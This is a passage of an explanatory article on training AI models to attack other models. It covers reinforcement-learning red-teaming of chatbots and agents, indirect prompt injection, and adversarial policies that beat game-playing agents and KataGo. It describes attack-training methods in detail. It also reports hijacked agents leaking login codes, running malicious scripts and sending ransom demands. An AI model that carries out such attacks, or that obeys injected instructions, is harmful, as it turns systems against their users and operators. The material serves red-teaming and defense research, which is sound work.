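# Models trained to attack other models, and how to defend AI systems that are becoming personal

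## How one model is trained to attack another

In a learned attack, someone trains one AI model, the attacker, to make another model, the target, produce an output or take an action that the target's operators forbid. Both are usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Companies and academic groups build attackers mainly for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before hostile parties do, but hostile parties could use the same method.

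The older and more familiar form of the problem is the static jailbreak, a fixed prompt written in advance that gets a model to break its rules. Developers can collect such prompts, train the model to refuse them and filter out any that still work. A trained attacker is harder to defend against because its attempts improve with practice against the target. A defence that blocks every known prompt can still fail against it, often badly.

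*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration. One language model, the attacker, wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a smaller model scored the chatbot's replies for offensiveness. Before the attacker was trained, 3.7% of its half a million questions drew offensive replies. After reinforcement learning, more than 40% did. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found one kind of question that worked and kept producing it. Both the higher success rate and the loss of variety result from how the training works.

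### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and hijacked agents

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, for instance by trying to extract instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, a bad actor turns the system away from what its user wants.

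Many people use "prompt injection" more widely, for any case where instructions from a less trusted source override the user's or developer's. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions and print them out. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, an email or a file that the model later reads while working for someone else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and lists indirect prompt injection separately. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, since in both the attacker is the person typing to the model, but a jailbreak gets past the model maker's limits on content, while a direct injection overrides a particular developer's instructions.

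Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are models with tools for sending email, running programs or moving money, because it can make them take unwanted actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to agents receiving trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single text, with no firm boundary between them. In CAISI's tests, hijacked agents sent a two-factor login code to a stranger, or downloaded and ran a malicious script. One scenario had the agent email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand.

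Making a model take an action is usually harder than making it write a sentence, because it has to pick the right tool and fill in valid details, such as the exact amount of a transfer. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on two sets of agent tests. In the set that tested a single decision by the agent, 95% of single attempts succeeded. The success rate fell to 24% in the other set, where the agent had to complete a whole task and an attack counted only if it changed the state of the simulated email or bank account. Training on broader data raised that rate to 52%, so the attacker's narrow training, rather than the target's resistance, explained part of the shortfall.

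### Attacker, target, judge, goal and access

Besides the attacker and the target, a learned attack needs a goal, a judge and some form of access to the target. The goal describes what the attacker must obtain, and training uses a list of goals. The judge is the program or model that decides whether an attempt reached its goal. To judge text, it is typically another language model or a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). To judge actions, it can be an ordinary program, such as one that checks whether an email was sent.

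Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access that an attacker can have to its target. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how any small change to the input would affect the output. With black-box access to scores, it can send inputs and see the probabilities that the target assigns to possible outputs. With black-box access to outputs alone, it sees only the finished text. Reinforcement learning can work with this last level of access, so it suits attacks on commercial models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface.

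Attacks also differ in how they reach the model. NIST distinguishes query access, the ability to send the model inputs, from resource control, the ability to alter material that the model will later read. Indirect injection depends on resource control. An attacker with little access to its real target can practise on a substitute. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker only against a one-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, then used it against twelve other models, including commercial ones. Researchers call it transfer when an attack developed on one model succeeds against another.

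### One training round

At the start of each round, the training program picks a goal from the list, and the attacker writes a message meant to achieve it. In Guo and colleagues' system, the attacker first writes a plan, which the target never receives.

The program then sends the message to the target and records the reply. A one-shot attack, such as an injection planted in a web page, ends there. In a conversation, the attacker sees the reply before writing its next message, and the exchange continues up to a limit, which Guo and colleagues set at five turns.

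The next step is scoring. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the conversation stops when the score reaches a set threshold or the turns run out. Other papers score only success (1) or failure (0).

Last, the program updates the attacker's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The target's parameters stay the same, except in self-play, which OpenAI's GPT-Red uses, where the target trains as well. Training repeats this cycle many times, each time with a slightly different attacker.

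In symbols, training looks for the attacker parameters θ that

maximise E[ J(g, c) ], with g ∼ D and c ∼ (A_θ, T)

Here A_θ is the attacker with parameters θ, and T is the target. D is the collection of goals, and g is one goal from it. J(g, c) is the judge's score for the conversation c, which is everything A_θ and T write to each other in pursuit of g. The sign ∼ means "sampled from". Both models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same goal can lead to many different conversations. E, the expected value, is the average score over all goals and conversations, weighted by their probability. If J can only be 0 or 1, E is the attacker's success rate. T has no θ because the target stays fixed during the optimisation.

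Most systems subtract a penalty, β · KL(A_θ ‖ A_ref), from the attacker's reward. The KL divergence measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model A_ref, normally the attacker before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the attacker's language fluent and varied but makes it somewhat less successful. Perez and colleagues trained attackers under penalties of different strengths. The attacker whose success rate passed 40% had the weakest penalty, while one under a stronger penalty wrote questions about as effective and as varied as those of paid human adversaries.

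### How scores change the attacker

Ordinary training shows a model the right answer and makes that answer more probable. Nobody has a list of right answers for attacking a new target, and a black-box target provides no gradient to follow. Reinforcement learning needs only a numerical score for each attempt the attacker makes. The update then raises or lowers the probability of each token in the attempt according to the attempt's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than expected.

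Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching mathematics to language models, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation and has since been adopted by many attack researchers. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (the usual measure of spread).

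Suppose four attempts score 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25, so the failures stand at −0.25 and the success at +0.75. The standard deviation is about 0.43, and dividing by it gives −0.58 for each failure and +1.73 for the success. The update therefore makes the wording of the successful attempt more probable and discourages the other three. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division introduces a bias and drops it, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25; the direction of the push is the same. With the division, the possible outcomes for a group of four are these:

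| Successes in four attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to discourage |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success and strongly discourages a lone failure. When all four attempts get the same score, they don't change the model. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) explains that when every answer in a group is correct, no attempt stands out because the scores have no spread. The same is true when every attempt fails. More generally, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail scores, the size of the whole update grows with the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is highest when half the attempts succeed.

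This is a problem for an attacker, because nearly every early attempt against a good defence fails. If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of four contains a success only about 4% of the time, and the attacker learns nothing from the other groups. Larger groups help. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and a group of that size would contain at least one success about 47% of the time. *Learning to Inject* (2026) recommends GRPO for this setting, on the grounds that relative scores carry a signal even when all scores are low. That is true only when the low scores differ, and they can differ only if the judge awards partial credit instead of returning just 0 or 1.

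When an attacker rarely succeeds, training can also cause mode collapse, the problem behind the repeated questions about being invisible. Yin and colleagues used plain GRPO to train an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. Training reinforced only the few prompts that worked, so the attacker's output narrowed towards them and it stopped exploring before it found anything that worked broadly. Single attempts succeeded 5% of the time on average. When the researchers changed the training to keep attempts varied and give rare successes more weight, the average rose to 87%.

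A score for a whole conversation also doesn't show which messages led to it. He and colleagues took successful conversations, removed one earlier turn at a time and sampled the target's final reply again. The attack still succeeded in 52.9% of cases, although plain GRPO would have rewarded the removed turn as much as any other.

The attacker maximises the judge's score, J, which is only a stand-in for harm. Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, flagging harmless replies and missing harmful ones. These errors distort the count in a one-off survey, but they do more damage in training, because a harmless reply that the judge wrongly flags earns the same reward as a real success, and each update steers the attacker towards more such replies. A high success rate on the training judge is therefore weak evidence that the attacks work until someone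 checks it independently. Nasr and colleagues reviewed their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

### Fixed prompts, repeated searches and trained attackers

A static jailbreak involves no optimisation at the time of use. Whoever has the prompt pastes it in, and it works or fails.

A search starts from scratch to find a prompt for each new case. GCG, a method from 2023, uses gradients to adjust a string of tokens, often a nonsensical one, until the target starts to comply. Nasr and colleagues report that optimising a string of 20 tokens this way takes 500 steps of 512 queries each. PAIR, also from 2023, has a language model propose a prompt, read the target's reply and revise the prompt over several rounds. Both are adaptive attacks, because their attempts within each case change with the target's behaviour.

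A trained attacker keeps what it has learned in its parameters. Training takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once, and afterwards the attacker can write a promising first attempt at a goal it has never seen. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit on image classifiers, where an attack makes small changes to a picture so that the model mislabels it. During training, the attacker's success rate rose by up to 13.2% and its queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9%. On pictures outside the training set, it produced up to 17% more successful attacks than standard methods that treat each picture as a separate problem, with 31% fewer queries. These gains are modest and come from a different kind of model, but they isolate the effect of carrying experience from one case to the next.

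*Learning to Inject* uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a way that is close to a search. It applies the algorithm to one pairing of an attacker's goal and a user's task at a time, and continues until the attack scores perfectly or the query budget runs out.

### Why repeated attempts matter

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR). This is either the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which at least one of a stated number of attempts works. The two can differ widely, so a rate means little without the number of attempts. Yin and colleagues report both, using ASR@1 for single attempts and ASR@10 for at least one success in ten.

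If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after a hundred attempts, and about 95% after three hundred. A program can make a hundred attempts in minutes, and one success is enough to steal a password, so a target that resists 99 attacks in 100 is still unsafe.

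Real attempts are not independent, partly because cases differ in difficulty. If attacks always succeed on one case in a hundred and never on the other 99, the single-attempt success rate is again 1%, and it is still 1% after a hundred attempts on each case. CAISI's measurements fall between this extreme and full independence. Its staff ran attacks on five hijacking tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when they tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. Some of the tasks were much harder than others. The average also doesn't show how much the tasks differ in consequence, from an innocuous email to the ransom scheme.

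Attempts also resemble one another, especially when the attacker's output has collapsed. The plain GRPO attacker of Yin and colleagues succeeded in 5% of single attempts. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded at least once in about 40% of cases, but the measured figure was 13%. Some of that gap probably also comes from some cases being harder than others. Guo and colleagues point out that providers may also cap the number of queries or block a client who keeps triggering violations, so a failed attempt can prevent the next one.

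Unlike these dependencies, which all favour the target, learning favours the attacker. In an invented example, an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each of its first 50 attempts and, having learned from them, a 5% chance on each of the next 50. If the attempts are otherwise independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^50 × 0.95^50, or about 95%, against 63% for an attacker that stays at 1%. If what it learned carries over, it starts the next case at 5%. Yin and colleagues found such carry-over on a large scale. They trained their improved attacker on 100 examples from a single question-answering dataset and tested it on twelve other benchmarks, including document retrieval, long texts and computer code. On every benchmark, at least one of ten attempts worked in 99% or more of the cases. The target was always Meta-SecAlign-8B, so the attacker had learned one model's weaknesses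 and could exploit them on tasks it had never practised.

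## Game-playing agents beaten by trained opponents

The first clear demonstration of a learned attack came from simulated sports, three years before Perez and colleagues trained an attacker against a chatbot. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues took simulated robots that another group had trained to play two-player physical games, and trained new opponents solely to beat them. In this field, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from what it observes, and an adversarial policy is one that makes a particular opponent play badly.

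The robots should have been hard to beat, because they had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps (single ticks of the simulation) against opponents that had also trained to win. They learned by self-play, which here meant playing randomly chosen older versions of their opponents.

### Freezing the target

When both players in a game keep learning, the best response to each player keeps changing. Gleave and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the target's parameters fixed. They argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

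For the attacker, a frozen target is part of the environment, much like gravity or the floor. Suppose the game is in state s, the attacker takes action a and the target takes action b. The simulation's rules give the probability P(s′ | s, a, b) of each next state s′. If the target's policy π is fixed, each of its actions has a fixed probability in each state, and averaging over them gives

P_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

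For continuous actions, such as forces on a joint, the sum becomes an integral. The target's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the attacker faces a single-player Markov decision process, the standard problem that reinforcement learning solves. The attacker doesn't need to know π. It plays, observes the result and receives a positive score for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw.

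Training the attacker took 20 million timesteps, under 3% of what the least-trained target had needed, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

The clearest result came from the game You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker, trained through self-play, won 47% of games. The trained attacker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the attacker played as goalkeeper, also stayed on the ground, and beat most of its targets.

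The attack worked less consistently in sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while moving to tackle the attacker, but against two other targets the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. In a version of sumo with four-legged robots, the attack did poorly.

### Why lying down worked

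An attacker that lies on the floor isn't playing well and might have won simply because its behaviour was strange. To test this, Gleave and colleagues also tried opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts but less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win in most of the games.

A second experiment tested whether the attack worked through what the target observed. The researchers "masked" the runner in You Shall Not Pass by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. Masking made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But the masked runner won 99% of games against the attacker, which had beaten the unmasked runner 86% of the time. The attacker behaved identically in both cases, so its success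 must have depended on the runner observing it.

The researchers then recorded the target network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to choose an action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against an ordinary opponent. Activations recorded against the attacker were the least probable under this model, which fits the idea that the attacker wins by producing observations unlike any from the target's training. But activations against the random opponent were only slightly more probable, and the random opponent almost never won at You Shall Not Pass. Unfamiliarity is therefore only part of the explanation; the attacker's training found unfamiliar positions that also made the target fall.

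Gleave and colleagues suspect that a target becomes easier to attack as its opponent controls more of its input. The target receives 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions but only 15 for a four-legged one's, which would explain why the attack did poorly in four-legged sumo. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, which could also explain the result.

### The patched robot and its new attacker

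The obvious defence was to train the runner further against the attacker that had beaten it, which cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%. But a runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against a mixture of the two worked better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half before the extra training.

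Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack against the patched runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attackers had, and they also beat the original runner. This was the first evidence for a pattern that recurs in later work, in which further training against an attack stops that attack but a new attacker finds another. However, the new attackers had to switch to lying flat and tripping the runner, so the patch may have blocked the purely visual attack. The researchers took this as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale.

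Game theorists call the underlying quantity exploitability. For a target with policy π,

exploitability(π) = max_α u(α, π) − v

where u(α, π) is the average score of attacker α against the target, and v is the score the attacker would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute the maximum in a large game, because it ranges over every possible attacker. A successful trained attacker puts a floor under it, while an unsuccessful one establishes very little, since a better attacker may exist.

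### KataGo

The robots played worse than humans would, so their weakness might have been due to limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that possibility in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them.

KataGo's neural network proposes moves, and a search then examines possible continuations. Search effort is measured in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but he had a two-stone head start. Before the match he called winning an even game "currently impossible" (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats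 AI KataGo 2-1*).

Wang and colleagues' attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It ran the network to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. A new attacker with random parameters would have lost nearly every game, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger versions as it improved. These versions were available because KataGo's developers publish its whole training history.

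The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It drew KataGo into passing when the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

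The researchers trained an attacker again, this time against the patched program, and got a different attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the attacker then encircles and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

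This "cyclic" attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. More search by KataGo made the attack less successful but did not stop it. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games against unpatched KataGo. The attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, far more than the first attack.

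In a comment on the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author argues that the ring causes the error. The program solves similar problems when no large ring is present, and the error often disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring.

Like the robot on the floor, the cyclic attacker is a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. But people can learn its strategy. An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper studied its games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine stones, whereas Shin had needed to receive two. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, says the Go champion Ke Jie made a similar claim in a livestream, that deliberately foolish play can beat the best programs even after giving them nine stones. He made the remark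 in passing and without game records, but it agrees with the published experiment.

Without retraining, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low for an attack, but still surprising because the attacker loses to amateurs.

### Attempts to harden Go programs

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computation as its original training, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

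Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three kinds of defence in more depth. The first was KataGo's continued training on known attack positions. A retrained cyclic attacker again beat the December 2023 network, and another attacker found a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training, but a different cyclic attacker, which used a larger ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

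Their second defence alternated between training the target and training a new attacker for nine rounds. In each round, the target played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving. A new attacker then trained against the updated target. The final target beat every attacker from earlier rounds, but at 65,536 visits it still lost 42% of games to the last attacker, which was trained with 26% as much computation as the target.

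The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their targets, but the last attacker beat those same targets. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training, and that their targets were no more robust than the final target.

Tseng and colleagues' third defence was to change the network's design. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up from small patches and might therefore misjudge a ring of stones that spans much of the board. The researchers instead trained a strong program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A cyclic attacker beat that program too. This leaves self-play training as a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would correct its error.

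The table compares attackers from before each defence with attackers trained against it. Visits are the target's.

| Defence | Win rate of earlier attacker | Win rate of newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 91% at 512 (gift); 65% at 4,096 (cyclic) |
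| Nine rounds of attack and defence | low single digits | 81% at 512; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 |

Every one of these defences would look successful from the middle column alone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a result of that kind. It tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, and the original cyclic attacker's success rate fell from 70.4% to 23.9% over 720 games that began with a ring already on the board. The attacker was not trained against the new network, so the figure can't show how the design would fare against one that was.

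The defences helped to some extent. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attacker won 27% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Attacks also came to require more computation, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this sort could raise that requirement beyond what an attacker has available. However, finding attacks takes more computation than learning to stop them. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers' training used 18 times as much computation as the target's additional training, which limited how many attacks the target could learn from.

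These percentages are now out of date for KataGo itself. KataGo's training site lists a stronger network from March 2026, nearly two years newer than the last one Tseng and colleagues attacked.

Recent results on other games are mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The attackers earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against versions with more self-play training, so self-play did make the program harder to exploit in this game. The attackers were small networks, and stronger ones might have earned more.

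*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 trained attackers, each with different training settings, against six defended agents. The attackers altered the agent's observations instead of playing against it. The 5% of settings that produced the strongest attacks on one defence overlapped little with the top 5% for another. A developer who reuses settings that worked against someone else's defence is therefore likely to overestimate how robust their own is.

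### From games to language models

The argument about a frozen target applies unchanged to language models. A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed between releases, so an attacker can treat the model as part of its environment and learn what works. The attacker doesn't have to be more capable than its target, just as the cyclic attacker didn't have to be good at Go. The patched programs still lost, and Yin and colleagues found something similar with Meta-SecAlign-8B, whose training against prompt injection did not stop an attacker trained against it.

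The rules of Go determine who has won, so the attacker's reward contains none of the judging errors that can mislead an attacker trained against a chatbot. Go is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so a program that gets better at resisting attacks is getting better at winning. A chatbot has to resist attackers and still help everybody else, so refusing every request would make it secure but defeat its purpose.

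The fixed rules also help the defender. A Go player can only pass or play on one of at most 361 points, while a chatbot accepts almost any text. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because its narrow range of moves and zero-sum scoring should make defence easier. They infer from the failure of their defences that more open-ended systems will be harder to protect. This inference is reasonable, but it rests mainly on one game and one family of training methods, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

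The researchers had much better access to their targets in the games than an attacker would have to most commercial chatbots. They could run the targets on their own machines as often as they liked, and could train the attacker against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo. An outsider with a limited number of queries may have to train an attacker against a different model and then use it on the target. In Go, the attacker lost most of its success when transferred this way.

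A defender could also update the target while an attacker is learning to exploit it, as Tseng and colleagues suggest. The attacker would then lose the fixed target that made the robots and KataGo so easy to study. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains attacker and target language models together, but this changes the target only during development. Once the developer releases the target with fixed parameters, a new attacker can start learning to exploit it.

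## Attackers trained to talk a chatbot or an agent into misbehaving

In 2022 Perez and colleagues trained an attacker to write single questions for a chatbot, because paying people to write them is expensive and produces little variety. The chatbot answered each question once, and that answer determined the attacker's score. Researchers have since trained attackers to hold conversations and to talk agents into taking forbidden actions.

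### DialTree

DialTree, which Guo and colleagues published in October 2025, trains an attacker for conversations of up to five turns. Reinforcement learning describes such a task by its states, actions and rewards. Here the state after t turns is the goal and the whole conversation so far:

s_t = {g, (c_1, q_1, r_1), …, (c_t, q_t, r_t)}

where g is the goal, c_i is the attacker's private plan at turn i, q_i is the message it sends and r_i is the target's reply. The attacker's action is to write the next plan and message. The reward is 1 if any reply in the conversation scores above 0.5 on HarmAug-Guard, a classifier of harmful text, and 0 if none does.

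The attacker started as an ordinary safety-trained model with eight billion parameters. Guo and colleagues first had it imitate 397 example conversations to weaken its safety training and teach it to write a plan before each message. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 500 goals.

Plain GRPO starts every attempt from the first message. The conversations soon diverge, so comparing their scores reveals little about any one message. DialTree instead has the attacker write four alternative messages at each point, sends all four and continues separately from each reply. Comparing two branches that share three turns and differ from the fourth helps isolate the effect of the fourth message. If one branch succeeds and the other fails, the updates to the shared messages partly cancel, so training mostly changes how the attacker writes the messages after the split.

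Four alternatives at every turn would produce 1,024 conversations per goal by the fifth turn, so DialTree prunes branches. It drops a branch if the attacker's output lacks a plan or a message, or if a classifier finds that the conversation no longer relates to the goal. If too many branches remain, it keeps a random selection. In a smaller experiment on three targets, the filters mattered more than the tree. Switching off both filters cut the success rate by 25 percentage points on average, while keeping them but replacing the branches with separate conversations cut it by 9.8 points.

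Branching also made the training conversations more varied, which should help prevent mode collapse. Guo and colleagues used Self-BLEU to measure how much wording the conversations shared, with lower scores meaning more varied text. The score fell from 0.554 without branching to 0.160 with four branches, then rose to 0.269 with eight, as the extra branches began to resemble the others.

About 60% of the attacker's early conversations failed, and training on each failure made every token in it less likely, including the markers that separate the plan from the message. The attacker gradually stopped following the format, and within 40 steps almost every conversation contained a malformed turn and the reward had fallen to near zero. Guo and colleagues fixed this by exempting the markers from the update whenever a conversation scored below its group's average.

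They tested the finished attacker on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with one conversation per request and no branching. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. The success rate averaged 81.5% across twelve targets, 44.2 percentage points higher than that of X-Teaming, the best of eight other methods.

| Target | DialTree | Best of the eight other methods |
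|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 90% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 87.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 86.5% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 48% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 75% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 71% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 89.5% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B (Google) | 88.5% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 83% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 43% |
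| GPT-oss-20B (OpenAI) | 53.5% | 32% |

The attacker was trained only against a Llama model with one billion parameters, so all of these results show how well its attacks transfer to other models. GPT-oss-20B, one of the smaller targets, was the most resistant, which suggests that safety training matters more than size. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

The share of conversations in which the target gave a fully harmful reply rose from 26.1% on the first turn to about 60% on the fourth, then levelled off. When Guo and colleagues trained attackers with different turn limits, success rose with the limit up to five turns and fell slightly at seven. They suspect that a single score at the end of a long conversation gives the attacker too little information about what it did right.

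### Which turn earned the success?

DialTree gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. This is crude, because just over half of the earlier turns in successful conversations were unnecessary in the removal experiment by He and colleagues. Their system, TRACE, uses the same experiment during training to decide how much credit each turn gets.

TRACE records how far the judge's harmfulness score falls when it removes each turn before the last, and standardises these falls within the conversation to get a value z_t for each turn. The turn's share of the credit is then

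m_t = (1 − λ) + λ · (T − 1) · exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where T is the number of turns, the sum runs over all turns before the last, and λ sets how far the credit may depart from equal shares. The last turn always gets a share of 1. TRACE multiplies the conversation's ordinary GRPO advantage by m_t, and because the shares average 1, the total credit doesn't change.

In an invented conversation of four turns, removing the first turn lowers the final score by 0.6, removing the second lowers it by 0.1, and removing the third makes no difference. With λ at 0.5, the three turns get shares of about 1.70, 0.68 and 0.62. The attacker learns most from the opening message, even though the reply to it may have been harmless.

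The removal test can misjudge whether a turn is necessary. If two messages have the same effect, the attack still works when either one is removed, so both look unnecessary. The target's replies are also partly random, so a resampled reply can differ for reasons unrelated to the missing turn.

The test is nearly useless for failed conversations, because removing a turn left the outcome unchanged 94.1% of the time. TRACE instead compares each turn of a failed conversation with successful conversations against the same target. It assigns more blame to messages that were unusually harmful or unusually tame for that stage, or that strayed from the goal. It also adds a penalty for any refusal by the target.

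The comparison has to be specific to the target because models react differently to an attacker's early mistakes. An attacker could often recover from a refusal in the first two turns against Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but rarely against GPT-oss-20B. According to He and colleagues, TRACE raised the success rate by about 25% in relative terms over the best earlier attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

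Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, divide the credit without removing anything. Their judge scores every reply, and each message's advantage has two parts:

A_t = w_I · I_t + w_F · F_t

I_t, the immediate credit, compares the score of the reply at turn t with the scores at the same turn in other conversations about the same goal. F_t, the future credit, does the same for the total score of all later turns. The weights w_I and w_F balance the two. A message that draws a harmless reply but helps a later one succeed gets little immediate credit and a lot of future credit. A message sent after the success gets no credit for it, whereas whole-conversation credit would reward that message too.

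Park and colleagues tried fixed weights and weights that adapt to the spread of scores in each group. The two versions had average success rates of 97.88% and 98.26% across four targets and three sets of requests, compared with 86.58% for SEMA and 86.23% for TROJail, two earlier trained attackers. Because the two versions performed so similarly, the choice of weights seems to matter much less than giving each turn separate credit. The measure, ASR₅@3, seems generous because it counts a success within five turns in any of three attempts, so these rates are not comparable with DialTree's.

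### Learning when to stop

An attacker that keeps talking after it has succeeded wastes queries and may push the target back into refusing. Most systems avoid this by having a judge check every reply and end the conversation at the first success. Checking every reply takes extra computation. It also gives the judge several chances per conversation to mistake a failed attempt for a success, and the first such mistake ends the conversation.

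*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) trained an attacker to make this decision itself. At every turn after the first, the attacker reads the target's latest reply and writes a marker that either ends the conversation or continues it. If it continues, it writes the next message after the marker.

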